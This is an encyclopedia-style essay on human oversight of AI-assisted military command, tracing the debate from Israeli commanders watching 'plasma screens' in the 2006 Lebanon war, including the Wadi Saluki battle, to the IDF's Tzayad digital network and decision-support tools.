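# Human Oversight of AI-Assisted Military Command, from the 2006 Lebanon War to Today

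## Command, decision support and what oversight means

Human oversight of AI-assisted military command means the arrangements that keep officers in charge of, and answerable for, decisions that software helps to prepare. Armed forces have used decision software since the 1970s, but the newer tools do far more of the preparatory work. They pick vehicles out of drone video, draft plans, nominate targets and show the results on screens that a commander can read far from the fighting. Supporters hope for faster and better-informed decisions, while critics fear that officers will approve whatever the screen shows, forget how to work without it and lose touch with their troops. Much of the argument concerns the United States and Israel's military, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), whose officers have a strong tradition of leading from the front and great enthusiasm for technology.

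### From sensing to striking

Gideon Avidor's *Mission Command in the Israel Defense Forces* (2021) describes command as joining authority to action and responsibility, so that it exists only where other people carry out the orders and the commander answers for the result. On the commander's staff, intelligence officers estimate where the enemy is and what the enemy will do next. Operations officers turn the commander's aim into timings, routes and boundaries between units, and others look after artillery, supply and the wounded. For an air strike, the staff may find the target, check it, estimate the danger to civilians and match a weapon to it before the commander hears of it. The commander must then decide whether to order the strike.

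A decision-support system is software that does part of this staff work. It gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions, but a person decides whether to use force. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) places such systems along the "OODA loop", US colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

In the observing step, image-recognition models mark tanks, weapons or soldiers in live sensor feeds, and language software processes intercepted speech. The company Primer markets a tool that removes music and noise from intercepted audio, translates the Russian and summarizes it in bullet points. Orienting means combining many pieces of information into one picture. Palantir, a US data company, sells MetaConstellation, a platform that merges satellite, radar, acoustic, shipping and social-media data and alerts users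 when a condition they have set is met. A battlefield network then links sensors, maps and radios so that many units see the same picture. In The Jerusalem Post's 2009 article *IDF takes plasma screens to battlefield*, an Israeli officer explained that a commander can mark a target by touching the screen, and tanks, artillery and attack helicopters will all see it.

At the deciding step, the software proposes and ranks courses of action. In *רעות, תעוזה ותחבולנות* ("Comradeship, Daring and Stratagem"), two Israeli officers, D.B.D. and Bar (2026), describe COA-GPT, an experimental US Army tool that draws on American doctrine and the current deployment of forces. The commander discusses the problem with it in real time and gets plans back within seconds or minutes. The US researchers showed this in a simulation, not in a headquarters under fire. At the acting step, a decision-support system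 has little left to do, though it can pass the coordinates to an aircraft or a gun once a person has approved the strike.

Decision-support tools help with some parts of command more than others. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people. For people, researchers lack both accurate models and directly observed data, and data about war is already scarce. The enemy's actions therefore remain uncertain whatever software a staff buys. If that is right, the tools are best at finding and counting things and worst at predicting what the enemy will do, where a commander's judgment matters most.

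Unlike command and decision-support systems, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human input at the time. Such weapons have existed for decades; one is the Israeli Harpy, which seeks out radars. Some systems are harder to classify. Ukrainian firms sell modules that let a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the link to its operator, so the machine completes a mission that a person chose. *Chief IDF Armored Corps Officer* (Dombe, 2017) describes a more autonomous system that Guy Hasson, the chief officer of the Israeli Armored Corps, wanted for tanks. With his planned "automatic firing button", a tank would detect whoever was shooting at it and fire back within about 30 seconds.

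### Why one criticism does not fit every system

The phrase "military AI" covers everything above and much else, and Wood and colleagues want writers to avoid it wherever they can. They consider each type of system and note which objections apply to it. Clearview AI's face-matching software, which the company offered to Ukraine, draws familiar complaints about false matches and ethnic bias. Those complaints hardly apply to Primer's audio tool, which is more likely to fail by flagging a harmless local idiom as suspicious. US defence staff search their own regulations with a program named GAMECHANGER, which raises few worries so long as it mostly retrieves documents. A language model that rewrote the regulations would raise more concern, because it might replace a legal term with a near-synonym and so change what the rule permits. Software that schedules aircraft maintenance learns too little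 from catastrophic failures, because such failures often destroy the aircraft's data.

For command, the paper's most useful distinction is between software that processes intelligence and software that nominates targets. Analysts who let a program sort their intercepts give up some intellectual work but still have to choose whom to strike. With a ranked list of people or buildings, part of that choice has already been made, even when a person signs off every entry, because the way the options are framed inclines the reader to accept them. Autonomous weapons raise less of this worry, since no officer is relying on a recommendation at the moment of attack, and the questions about them concern reliability. Wood and colleagues ask, for instance, whether 800,000 images are enough to train a South Korean anti-tank missile, given that the same number of film frames would run for less than ten hours.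 The comparison is not a very good one, since well-chosen stills are more useful for training a classifier than consecutive frames, but whether the training data are sufficient is the right sort of question to ask about a missile, though it would be an odd one to ask about a planning tool.

The argument can be taken too far. Wood and colleagues concede that an intelligence tool and a target-nominating tool can make the same mistake, and an alert from something like MetaConstellation may lead to a strike with few steps in between. For reasons of length, they also leave out the circumstances in which people use a system, which matter a great deal. An analyst with a week to study a ranked list is in a different position from a duty officer with a queue. Some of the problem also comes from the people using these systems. If officers over-trust one kind of recommendation, that is a reason to check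 whether they over-trust other kinds, though it does not show how large the effect will be.

### Trust, skill and control

Overreliance means trusting a tool more than its accuracy in the situation warrants. Automation bias is the narrower tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, an intelligence officer might keep a building on the target list because the software ranks it high, even though the latest drone image shows families moving in. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment, as when a brigade commander drops a route-planning tool after one bad route and goes back to planning worse routes by hand.

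Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice after a tool takes over the work. An artillery battery has been deskilled if, after years of leaving its calculations to a computer, nobody can still do them with the map and printed tables when the computer fails.

A human is in the loop when a system cannot act until a person approves, as when a missile cannot launch until an officer turns a key. Meaningful human control also requires that the person has the time, information and authority to decide otherwise. The officer would have to see the footage behind the recommendation, have long enough to study it, and be free to refuse. Someone who approves every item unread is in the loop but lacks meaningful control. The reserve general Yaakov Bengo, writing about the future tank, describes a looser arrangement with a human "above the loop". In common usage, this means that a person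 supervises and can intervene but need not approve each action.

People who agree on keeping a human in the loop can disagree about why. In a footnote, D.B.D. and Bar treat human involvement as one of the current remedies for software that gives different answers to the same input and sometimes invents things, and they expect that this may change. The Ynetnews commentary *Why the IDF still needs boots on the ground* defends keeping a human because a human preserves responsibility and the possibility of restraint. Better software would weaken the case for a human who catches errors, but not the case for one who bears responsibility.

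### The man in the tank

The motto of the Israeli Armored Corps is *Ha'adam she'ba-tank yenatze'ah*, "The man in the tank will win". In *Father of Merkava tank dies at 86*, a 2010 obituary, Eli Senyor credits the phrase to Major General Israel Tal, who led the development of Israel's Merkava tank. Senyor gives no date or occasion for it, and the attribution is hard to trace further back. He also reports a similar remark by Tal, who was asked which existing tank was superior on the battlefield and answered that the one with the best crew would prevail. Tal had spent years building a tank, so it would be a mistake to read the motto as a complaint about machines. The IDF's *Reporter's Notebook* (2022) explains it in terms of the responsibility that a commander, loader, gunner and driver take for one another.

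Published cases of an officer using the motto in the debate over AI are hard to find, though it seems well suited to the subject. Bengo (2024) comes closest, but doesn't quote it. In *עתיד השריון* ("The Future of Armour"), Bengo invokes Tal on the four-man crew in support of more automation, adding that "digital entities" already work alongside the four and widen what the vehicle can do. Hasson, speaking as head of the corps whose motto it is, didn't quote it either, and said that wherever the human element takes part in firing, "the result is less favorable".

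Infantry officers have a shorter formula, *aharai*, "follow me", meaning that the officer goes first. It expresses an ideal of command presence, a commander's physical and personal contact with the troops who are fighting. An officer at the front sees the ground, shares the danger and can judge from soldiers' faces and voices how much longer the unit can fight.

Mission command is a different idea, though people often praise the two together. It means giving subordinates the aim and letting them choose how to reach it. In Avidor's account, the senior commander states the intention and the limits, makes sure the junior officer has understood, provides support, and then follows the battle and steps in only if necessary. The junior officer, who knows the local conditions best, picks the method and does not wait for instructions. This approach assumes that battle is too uncertain to plan in detail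 from above. It requires trust, patience with mistakes and considerable experience, which the IDF's promotion system is supposed to provide by requiring battalion commanders to have commanded a company first.

Avidor, a retired brigadier general, calls mission command a culture and not merely a technique. The IDF declared it the preferred style only in 2013, but Avidor holds that officers learned it from the army's beginnings. He is sympathetic to mission command, which makes his admissions about its limits more useful. He acknowledges that higher headquarters may restrict it in the limited operations between wars, when the public is watching, and that commanders in war tend to control their subordinates closely "to avoid mishaps". A network that shows a general every platoon makes close control easier, but it might equally let a captain see enough to act alone, and the technology does not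 determine which will happen.

"Follow me" and mission command can also conflict. A division commander who goes forward with one battalion may lose track of the others, and one who trusts the battalion commanders has less reason to go forward.

### How "quality" changed its meaning

Israeli strategists have always assumed that their army would be outnumbered and would have to win on quality. Ran Heilbrunn (2024), in *The IDF's Cult of Technology*, argues that the meaning of "quality" changed. In 1948 David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, attributed the country's endurance to "our intellectual and moral superiority". Drawing on work by Brigadier General Meir Finkel, Heilbrunn writes that army officials began in the 1990s to use the word to mean equipment and technology instead.

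The main evidence is a 1997 essay by Major General Isaac Ben-Israel, who soon afterwards took charge of Israel's defence research agency. Armies usually spend money to close gaps where they are weak, but Ben-Israel proposed that Israel invest where it already led, in the air force and intelligence, and "drag the war into these areas". Enemies trying to close their own gaps would then have to compete where Israel was strongest. He gave infantry and armour low priority because they belonged to the kind of war that is decided by numbers, which he thought Israel should avoid. In 2020 two other officers wrote that digital superiority "is measured in relation to ourselves", which Heilbrunn takes as a sign that the enemy was no longer being taken into account.

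Heilbrunn offers a social explanation. Defence budgets shrank, the educated middle class grew less willing to serve in combat, and the occupation of southern Lebanon and the first Palestinian uprising made the public more sensitive to casualties. Machines seemed to offer a way to spend less, rely on fewer conscripts and lose fewer lives. Siboni and Winner, in *What happened to the IDF*, also place the turning point in the 1990s, but they blame the army's growing involvement in politics during the Oslo peace process. They list an excessive focus on technology among many later factors that made matters worse and eroded commanders' independence. An article from JISS, an Israeli think tank, objects that critics of high technology seldom say clearly what the army should have done instead.

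Essays by generals show how generals wrote, and probably what they wanted to buy, but they are poor evidence of how a company commander behaved in a village in Lebanon. The older meaning also survived. In *והרי התחזית* ("And Now the Forecast"), a road map for bringing AI into the IDF, Cohen-Inger and Kaminka report discomfort and even resistance within the IDF to the idea of technology replacing human presence in the field, and they propose AI as a complement to soldiers. Still, the newer usage has lasted. D.B.D. and Bar put comradeship and daring in their title, but expect the army's renewed "qualitative advantage" to come from artificial intelligence.

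### Deference, lost skill and distance

Critics of these tools often treat three worries as one: that officers defer to machines, lose skills, and command from too far away. Any of these can happen without the others.

After the 2006 Lebanon War, critics attacked Israeli commanders for staying in command centres in Israel and, as The Jerusalem Post put it, watching the fighting on plasma screens. Screens that only show a battle give no advice, so deference to a machine's advice is a poor description of whatever went wrong. The network that the army introduced later let commanders stay near the fighting. Lappin, in *'Digital Ground Army' will help IDF battalion commanders win next war*, quotes a military source on the commander who rides in an armoured carrier near the front line and still knows what the command post behind is seeing. That commander is no longer far from the battle but may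 still be misled by a wrong symbol on the map.

Skill loss and overreliance can each occur without the other. A planner who checks every machine-drafted plan and rightly accepts most of them is not overreliant, but after five years may be unable to write a plan from scratch. A new staff officer whose skills are intact can still approve a bad target without checking it properly at four in the morning.

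Each worry also requires different evidence. To show deference, a researcher needs cases in which the machine was wrong and the officer could have noticed but went along with it anyway. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because officers should approve most of what a mostly accurate machine produces. To show lost skill, the researcher has to see how people perform with the tool switched off and compare that with a record of how well people did before they had it. To show that distance mattered, a historian has to establish where the commander was, what the commander would have learned further forward, and whether it would have changed an order. A remedy for one worry can also worsen another, since a network that frees commanders to leave the command post gives them one more thing to depend on.

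## Lebanon 2006 and the commanders who stayed behind the border

On 12 July 2006, fighters from Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Shiite movement in Lebanon, crossed into northern Israel, killed three soldiers and abducted two. Israel responded with air strikes. Within two nights, its aircraft destroyed most of Hezbollah's long-range rocket launchers in an attack that lasted about 35 minutes. Lieutenant General Dan Halutz, the chief of staff and a former fighter pilot, told the prime minister that Israel had won the war. But Hezbollah still had its short-range rockets, which Giora Romm numbers at 13,000 in *A Test of Rival Strategies*, and it fired between 100 and 200 a day into Israel. From 17 July, Israeli ground troops raided towns and villages just over the border, where they met much stiffer resistance than they expected. The army called up about 60,000 reservists in stages, but began a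 large push towards the Litani River only in the last days, as the UN Security Council approved a ceasefire. The fighting stopped on 14 August, after 34 days. About 120 Israeli soldiers died, and Kober (2008), in *The Israel defense forces in the Second Lebanon War*, puts Lebanese civilian deaths at 1,187.

### "Leaders, not managers"

In September about 100 retired Israeli generals met Halutz twice to tell him what had gone wrong. As The Washington Times (2006) reported, they criticised brigade commanders for following the battle on drone video from control centres in the rear instead of being in the field with their troops. One of them said that the army "needs leaders, not managers". The generals were hardly neutral, since most were armour and infantry men angry at having an airman in charge of a ground war.

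But Halutz partly agreed with them. Kober reports that both he and Matan Vilnai, a former deputy chief of staff, blamed senior commanders' tendency to run the battle from headquarters in the rear. Halutz conceded that working from plasma screens "may have changed the focus of our command". Vilnai was more critical: "You can run McDonald's using plasma screens, not a battle."

The most specific accusations come from the army's own after-action probes, which Barbara Opall-Rome described in Defense News that autumn. In excerpts that the DefenseTech blog reprinted as *Tech Terrible for Israeli Ops?*, she wrote that the investigators had found "egregious cases" of commanders relying on sensor feeds when they should have moved forward to look at a critical point. "Plasma" had become a derisive term for command by network. She singled out two divisions whose commanders had too little contact with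 their own forces. The commander of one, 162 Division, reportedly ran the whole war from deep inside Israel and crossed the border only twice, very briefly each time. The other was probably 91 Division. *We Were Caught Unprepared*, a US Army history of the war (Matthews 2008), reports that investigators found that commanders in that division "were not present with their troops during important battles".

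It is harder to establish how common this was. Matthews cites an Israeli source for the claim that only one of 11 brigade commanders ever crossed into Lebanon. Russell Glenn of RAND, a US research institute, interviewed Israeli officers for *All Glory Is Fleeting* (2012) and also writes of brigade commanders who never entered the country.

But commanders who stayed behind the border were not necessarily far from the fighting. By 5 August the main ground force had advanced no more than four miles into Lebanon. The Carmeli Brigade, a reserve infantry formation, had its headquarters in a bunker about 50 metres on the Israeli side, according to the operations officer of its reconnaissance battalion, whose memoir of the war appeared on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional development. A colonel in that bunker would count as a commander who stayed in Israel, yet might have been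 within an hour or two's walk of the fighting. Kober lists three division headquarters as being in the rear, but two of them, at Metula and Biranit, were more or less on the border. Only 162 Division's, at Rosh Pinna, was well back from it, so the charge is most likely to hold there.

### Twenty-four tanks in Wadi Saluki

Wadi Saluki is a steep valley between Metula and the Litani. Tanks heading west had to go down into it and climb a hill on the other side, with mountains all around. The village of Ghandouriyeh, at the top of the hill, overlooks the river and has roads leading out in several directions. The Jerusalem Post reported that officers of 162 Division later called the wadi the "gateway to the Litani".

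Matthews writes that Brigadier General Guy Zur, the division's commander, spent more than a week planning to take Ghandouriyeh, and that a higher headquarters cancelled the plan every time the division began to carry it out. The Jerusalem Post reported in July 2026 that Hezbollah noticed the Israeli movements and had an ambush ready.

Zur understood the risk to his tanks. Before they moved, he sent soldiers of the Nahal infantry brigade by helicopter to the outskirts of Ghandouriyeh and the neighbouring village of Farun to hold the high ground and cover the column below. They seem to have landed unopposed. Matthews thinks they probably occupied several buildings and did little to clear the slopes above the wadi. On 12 August they reported that the area was secure.

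Twenty-four Merkava tanks of 401 Armoured Brigade then started across the wadi. A collapsed building blocked the two leading tanks. While the column looked for another way through, a mine or large bomb exploded behind those two tanks and collapsed the road. At the same moment, a laser-guided Kornet missile struck a company commander's tank, killing him and his crew, and many more missiles followed within seconds. Merkavas can lay a smokescreen to hide from missile crews, but according to the IDF, none of the tank crews in the wadi did so. A tank soldier recalled that they had driven in believing the infantry had cleared the area, and that Hezbollah's men then came out of houses and hiding places and shot at them as though on a shooting range.

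On the hill, missiles and mortars pinned down the infantry who were supposed to protect the tanks. According to Matthews, the infantry and the tanks did not coordinate at all. The trapped tank commanders called for artillery and air strikes, but Northern Command, the headquarters above the division, refused for fear of hitting Israeli troops.

Missiles hit 11 of the 24 tanks. Eight tank soldiers and four infantrymen died, by Matthews's count and most others, though The Jerusalem Post's 2026 article reports 11 dead and more than 50 wounded. The tank battalion's commander, Effie Defrin, was in the wadi. He left it on a ventilator and in an induced coma, according to The Jewish Independent (2022), and his deputy was also wounded. Defrin recovered, and twenty years later, as the IDF's spokesperson, he described the battle in an interview that Israel National News reported.

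The column did get across. According to a press account reproduced in Israel Matzav's *To understand what went wrong in the war, look at Wadi Saluki* (2006), the soldiers had reached the top of the hill by early morning on 13 August, after killing some 80 Hezbollah fighters. They were then ordered to halt. With the ceasefire due in 24 hours, the brigade's commander, Colonel Moti Kidor, and his men wondered why they had been sent in. The Jerusalem Post has put the start of the crossing both a few hours before the Security Council's vote and, in its *IDF report card*, a couple of hours after it. The vote took place on 11 August, New York time, and the tanks were under fire on 12 August, so most of the fighting must have come after the vote.

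### What a commander further forward could have changed

Opall-Rome wrote that the losses might have come from sheer misfortune or directly from the hands-off style of command. Examining each failure in the battle gives a mixed answer.

The mistaken report that the high ground was secure probably did the most damage. A senior officer on that hill could have asked which slopes the infantry had searched, and might have noticed that soldiers in a few buildings could not see much of the wadi. Drone video would have helped little because the enemy was indoors. But an officer on the hill might also have missed the missile teams for that reason, and Zur could have asked about the slopes by radio.

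The lack of coordination is a better argument against Zur. The infantry belonged to one brigade and the tanks to another, so unless he had put one under the other, he was the most junior officer with authority over both. If he or a deputy had been near the wadi, either could have held the tanks back until the two brigades had agreed who was watching which slope. Either might also have stopped the column when it met the collapsed building. In Rosh Pinna, Zur depended on each brigade's account of its own half of the operation.

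His presence would have made less difference to the rest. Northern Command refused the artillery. An officer on the spot could have given the infantry's positions more exactly, but a headquarters with good communications is a sensible place from which to argue with a superior. Crews that forget their smokescreens under fire need training, and an officer of the division said afterwards that the soldiers had not trained properly for this battle and that the division had little experience of using tanks and infantry together in such terrain. The week of cancelled orders and the decision to attack on the eve of a ceasefire both came from above. Timur Goksel, a former adviser to the UN peacekeepers in Lebanon, thought that the choice of route alone disqualified whoever made it.

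Going forward also carries risk. Defrin and his deputy led from the front, as the "follow me" tradition expects, and the battalion lost both of them in the middle of an ambush. Yehuda Wegman, a retired colonel who commanded an armoured brigade, argues in *The Struggle for Situation Awareness in the IDF* (2008) that a commander belongs wherever he can best influence the battle, and that the headquarters staff should be able to run the command post whenever he goes out. By that rule, two short visits in a month seem far too few, but riding in one of the leading tanks would also have been a mistake.

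Halutz raised the same problem when he asked, "At what level is 'Follow Me!' relevant?" Glenn takes the question as a sign that the chief of staff did not understand the purpose of visits to the front. That seems a little unfair, since nobody expects a general to lead a platoon in combat. Glenn argues more convincingly that even soldiers who only hear that their commander came forward remember it, and that a commander who has walked the ground knows what an order will demand of them. But visits are not enough by themselves. Romm recalls that earlier chiefs of staff, Moshe Dayan in 1956 and David Elazar in 1973, spent most of their time at the trouble spots of the front. Halutz visited Northern Command almost every day, but in Romm's judgment he still did not use enough personal influence to correct its ground operations.

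### A habit from the West Bank

Moshe Kaplinsky, the officer who best explains why commanders stayed back, had helped to put them there. He was deputy chief of staff from 2005 to 2007. Before that he led Central Command, which covers the West Bank, during the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. In *The IDF in the Years before the Second Lebanon War*, an essay for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, he writes that in those years "we also insisted that our brigade commanders remain in the rear".

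A commander watching screens at headquarters was in the best position to run a typical mission, which was the arrest of one man in Nablus or Jenin by a small force at night. Success depended on combining information from every intelligence source and getting it to the soldiers at the door. Few such raids ran at once, so the commander could follow each one down to the individual soldier, as Wegman describes. The raids were also seldom urgent. If bad weather kept the drones from seeing, the commander postponed the arrest until the following night, because a day's delay did no harm unless the man was on his way to carry out an attack.

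The army had also learned that going forward could get a commander killed. On 15 November 2002, Colonel Dror Weinberg, the brigade commander in Hebron, went to a path outside the city to look for a cell that had just opened fire there, and its members killed him. Kaplinsky refers critics of the policy to the debate that followed. He can also point to a fall in the number of Israelis killed in attacks, by his figures from 260 in 2002 to 17 in 2006.

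Kaplinsky is ambivalent about the label. He insists that the brigade and battalion commanders "were never 'plasma commanders'" and that the army did them an enormous disservice. Yet he also says that this is where the army created the phenomenon, and he later admits that in Lebanon "some of us stayed close to our plasma screens". These statements are consistent if he means that the officers were doing what the army had taught them to do. His admission is more believable than his defence of the officers, because he has his own reputation to protect. He was Halutz's deputy, and Halutz sent him north during the war to take over much of the running of Northern Command.

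Kaplinsky saw the screens as one consequence of the high command's larger failure to make the army understand that it was at war. His other example is a division commander in Lebanon who put off an operation because of the weather, which might have been the right decision in Nablus. Wegman's explanation is similar but broader. He describes two cultures of warfare, one in which soldiers' lives come before the mission and one in which the mission comes first, and argues that commanders trained only in the first could not switch to the second in a month. In his view, officers became fixated on their screens as a result.

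Both men are explaining a habit, which can persist after the reasons for it are gone, even if no one trusts a machine too much. But operations in the West Bank did leave units dependent on technology in one way. According to Kober, Halutz said after the war that units had cancelled missions because they had no visual intelligence, that this was unacceptable, and that the IDF should find out how it had picked up the practice. These units had come to need visual intelligence, whether or not they trusted it too much.

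### The war of a reserve battalion

The Carmeli operations officer's memoir is a good test of the plasma charge, because it describes a miserable war in which screens hardly appear. The battalion had existed for three years and had never held a full battalion exercise. Its intelligence officer had no background in intelligence, and its operations officer, the memoirist, had taken no course for the job. This was the result of cuts to training budgets. According to Kaplinsky, the army's training budget fell from a billion shekels in 2001 to half that in 2006, and the reserves' training budget fell from about 500 million to about 150 million, and was zero in 2003. Senior officers also lacked training. Matthews reports that Brigadier General Erez Zuckerman, a naval commando by background, led a reserve armoured division into the war without ever having trained with tanks. He resigned afterwards,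 saying that he had failed.

The army called up the battalion about two weeks after the abduction. Within three hours of reaching a base in the southern desert, while soldiers were still sorting through equipment that did not fit, the battalion was told to fly north and attack across the border that night. Nobody had adjusted the rifle sights. The battalion got a little time to train when the air campaign paused for 48 hours after a strike killed Lebanese civilians.

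In the years before the war, the battalion had studied a plan for fighting Hezbollah, but its superiors now dropped it. 91 Division issued contradictory missions, sometimes six or seven a day, all by word of mouth. It never gave the brigade an operations order during the war.

The memoirist blames much of this on Systemic Operational Design, a planning method that some Israeli generals had enthusiastically adopted. Instead of following a fixed sequence of steps, planners using it treat a conflict as a system, map the relationships and tensions within it, and adapt as they change. The memoirist compares the officers to soldiers in a dark room. Ordinary planning gives them a rope to follow to the exit, whereas the new method dropped a net over all of them, and each set off along a different strand. Shimon Naveh, the reserve general who promoted the method, taught the memoirist at Tel Aviv University,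 where he used to call officers who struggled with it idiots.

The memoirist never saw inside the division's headquarters, so the link between the method and the chaos is an inference. People who examined the division's orders came to much the same view. Ron Tira, an air force campaign planner, told Matthews that the orders were impossible to understand. According to Kober, Yoram Yair, the retired general who investigated the division, expected plain objectives but found phrases such as "swarmed, multi-dimensional, simultaneous attack". Gabi Siboni's *Command in the IDF* (INSS, 2007) argues that the decline was longer, and that army command had come to resemble the procedures of a civilian bureaucracy and lost the clear order at its centre.

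Technology did hurt this battalion, but not in the way the retired generals had complained about. The army had just issued encrypted mobile phones to commanders and staff officers, who stopped using their radio nets. Everyone on a radio net hears every report, so each officer can follow the battle, whereas a phone call informs only two people. The battalion's officers did not know what was happening around them and received no intelligence about the enemy on either of their two entries into Lebanon. When they found a transistor radio in an empty house, they listened to the civilian news. Soldiers learned where Hezbollah was when it fired at them, while some headquarters a few miles away had live video.

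The memoir describes two cases that bear on command presence. In the first, the battalion commander, whom the memoirist admired more than any other superior, had barely slept for ten days and dozed off during an engagement. Glenn observes that a computer screen cannot show whether a leader needs a few hours' sleep or has run out of courage. A brigade commander visiting the battalion might have seen which it was and made him rest. In the second case, the commander's presence did not help. When anti-tank missiles killed nine soldiers of a paratroop battalion, its commander was there but froze, and the Carmeli soldiers had to carry the casualties back to the border.

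That was probably the disaster in the village of Debel, where missiles hit a house full of reservists, killing nine and wounding 31. Kober uses it to show how years of policing had affected the army. Soldiers in the West Bank had sheltered in houses because the walls stopped rifle bullets, and in Lebanon they were ordered to do the same against an enemy whose missiles could bring the house down. The historian Michael Oren, whom the Australian Army Research Centre quotes, compared the army of those years to "a large SWAT team". The tank crews had lost ability because they had been manning checkpoints, not because a tool had taken over their work, so this was not the kind of deskilling that automation can cause.

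Policing had also made casualties very hard to accept. Elazar Stern, who headed the army's manpower branch, said that the chief of staff heard about every casualty and that a single casualty once stopped an entire battle. He added that superiors' remarks about what not to risk affected commanders in the field. Good communications may have done some harm here by letting people far from the fighting interrupt it, but only because those people were already so worried about losses.

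These explanations suggest that command from plasma screens deserves less of the blame than the retired generals gave it. Glenn connects the two explanations, arguing that orders conflicted partly because leaders did not go forward to see conditions for themselves. The Carmeli battalion's experience only partly fits this argument, because it received its first contradictory orders in the southern desert, before any of its commanders could have gone to look at the ground. The argument is more plausible once the battalion was in Lebanon. A division commander who had spent a night with it, and seen its soldiers carrying crates of missiles and six-packs of water over terraced hills, would probably have changed its mission less often.

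### What the Winograd Commission found

The Israeli government set up a commission of inquiry under the retired judge Eliyahu Winograd. In the official English summary of its final report, the Winograd Commission (2008) called the war "a serious missed opportunity" and found serious failings in the high command, above all in the ground forces. It held the IDF mainly responsible for the military failure, but also blamed the politicians for indecision. After the first days, Israel could reasonably have either struck a short, hard blow and stopped, or mounted a large ground operation to clear southern Lebanon. For weeks the government and the general staff did neither, in what the commission called a period of "equivocation". This largely explains why units waiting at the border received contradictory orders, with missions that changed from one hour to the next.

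The commissioners accepted that the government was entitled to order the final offensive, but they found no serious discussion, among politicians or officers, of whether 60 hours were enough to achieve anything useful. They also found no explanation of why Israel tried so hard to gain extra time for the operation and then stopped before the ceasefire, which is much the same question Kidor's soldiers were asking on their hill.

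The summary contains nothing about where commanders were during the fighting. Its 41 numbered paragraphs do not mention screens, rear headquarters or visits to the front. The only passage about following the battle in real time concerns the politicians, and it complains that they seem not to have known the details of the fighting. The commissioners present the summary as a list of highlights and chose not to draw conclusions about individuals, so the omission does not clear Zur or anyone else. But it does suggest that the commissioners, who had questioned many of the commanders and had access to classified material, did not think the location of brigadiers was among the main reasons for the result. Any support in Winograd for the plasma charge would have to come from outside these conclusions.

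### Screens that gave no advice

The equipment was modest by later standards. Opall-Rome called Lebanon Israel's first digitized ground war, but Kober, writing in 2008, notes that the ground forces had not finished becoming a digital army. Commanders had drone video, digital maps and the new phones. The published accounts of their headquarters describe nothing like today's AI. No software ranked targets for Zur or proposed a route through the wadi, and the report that the high ground was secure came from soldiers. The war is therefore not a test of automation bias.

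Kober criticizes a "cult of technology" among generals who expected precise fire from the air to win the war and therefore neglected the ground forces. The screens in the headquarters followed from that strategy. If air strikes were going to win the war, it made sense to run a battle from a control centre, because the targets appeared there.

Two years before the 2006 war, *Overreliance on Technology in Warfare* (Bolia, 2004), published in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, had already warned against relying too heavily on technology. It used Israel's experience in the 1973 Yom Kippur War as a case study. Israel's tanks and aircraft had won a quick victory in 1967, but Egyptian missiles stopped large numbers of them in the first days of the 1973 war.

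The 1973 war provides the best available check on the role of the screens. Wegman quotes the Agranat Commission, which investigated the failures of that war, as finding that unit commanders went on controlling their forces from operations rooms after the fighting began. Commanders took hours to leave those rooms in the north and days in the south. Ariel Sharon, then a general at the Suez Canal, told the commission that he had urged his superior to order all commanders out of the operations rooms to learn what was happening. Routine was enough to keep commanders in those rooms, even without plasma screens.

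In 1973 the officers left their command posts, and the fighting on the Golan Heights turned within about a day. By Wegman's account, no such change came in the 34 days of the 2006 war. He attributes the difference to the army's six years of training only for policing, and that may be the full explanation. But the screens could also have played a part. An officer in 1973 had to leave the room to find out what was going on, whereas one in 2006 had a live picture on the wall that seemed to show him.

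## Israel's Digital Army Program and the AI-equipped tank

After 2006 the IDF kept its commanders' screens but put them into vehicles, so that officers could go forward and still see them. Nati Cohen, a former IDF chief communications officer, told C4ISRNET in 2021 that the drive to network the army grew out of the Lebanon war. Ground units had struggled to communicate with one another, and the air force and intelligence branches, which used data well, could not connect to them. The retired generals had instead complained of too much networking. Both accounts could be right, because some colonels had live video while a reserve battalion was left listening to the civilian news.

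### A map that everyone can mark

The Digital Army Program, called Tzayad in Hebrew, is a battlefield network that the Israeli company Elbit Systems develops with the IDF. Each user has a digital map, on a vehicle screen or handheld computer, that shows where the other users are. A commander who touches an enemy position on the map creates a digital target for every tank, gun and helicopter on the network, and one of them can then fire at it. Commanders also draw their battle plans on the map. With only a radio, they would have to read out each position and rely on every listener to find the same spot.

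A mark on the map is useful only if its coordinates are accurate. In a town, an error of 20 metres can move the mark from a house with a missile team in it to the house next door. Guy Hasson, the Armored Corps chief, said in 2017 that an error of that size was unacceptable and asked for accuracy to two metres, as Dombe reported.

The army first tested the system in 2009, in a five-day exercise for a war with Syria. Division 36, the main formation on the Golan Heights, had just installed it, and The Jerusalem Post wrote that the exercise "brought the plasma and the commanders out to the field". The simplest version, already in almost every army vehicle in the West Bank, was a digital map that the army updated every few months. Battalion commanders, and possibly company commanders, were to get a newer version called Torch 400. Such an exercise can show that the equipment works and that officers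 like it, but it is harder to learn in peacetime whether a brigade commander will go forward under missile fire and look at anything but the screen on arrival.

The Jerusalem Post also credited the system with preventing at least two friendly-fire shootouts in Gaza earlier that year, when troops tried out a few sets in combat. It named no unit, date or witness, and the officers it quoted worked for the command that was introducing the system. The claim is still plausible, because a map of friendly troops directly addresses the danger of firing on them. But the system protects only troops with a working set, and a gunner who learns to assume that blank areas of the map contain no friendly troops endangers any platoon whose set has failed.

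Lappin's military source described an officer in an armoured carrier near the front who still knew what the command post behind was seeing. This was the army's answer to the criticism that commanders in the 2006 war had led from plasma screens instead of from the front. Aviation Week's *Israeli Tzayad Network Brings HQ Into Battle* was less reassured. It advised anyone studying commanders "with their eyes glued to computer screens" to start with Israel's obsession with technology, which it said reached fever pitch after the war.

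### From shared map to weapon system

Hasson and Cohen both treat the 2014 Gaza war as the turning point. Hasson said the network proved stable for the first time and became "a network for the masses", and Cohen called the conflict Israel's first digital war. By 2020 the army was installing a version of the system called Digital Army Program 750, or Torch-X. Arkin (2020), in *Pressing on the screen*, described its use in the 77th Battalion, a tank battalion on the Golan. A gunner there touched the enemy on the screen instead of aiming the cannon by hand. Colonel Oren Matzliach, who led the system's development, said it had changed from a command-and-control system into a combat system that "operates weapons".

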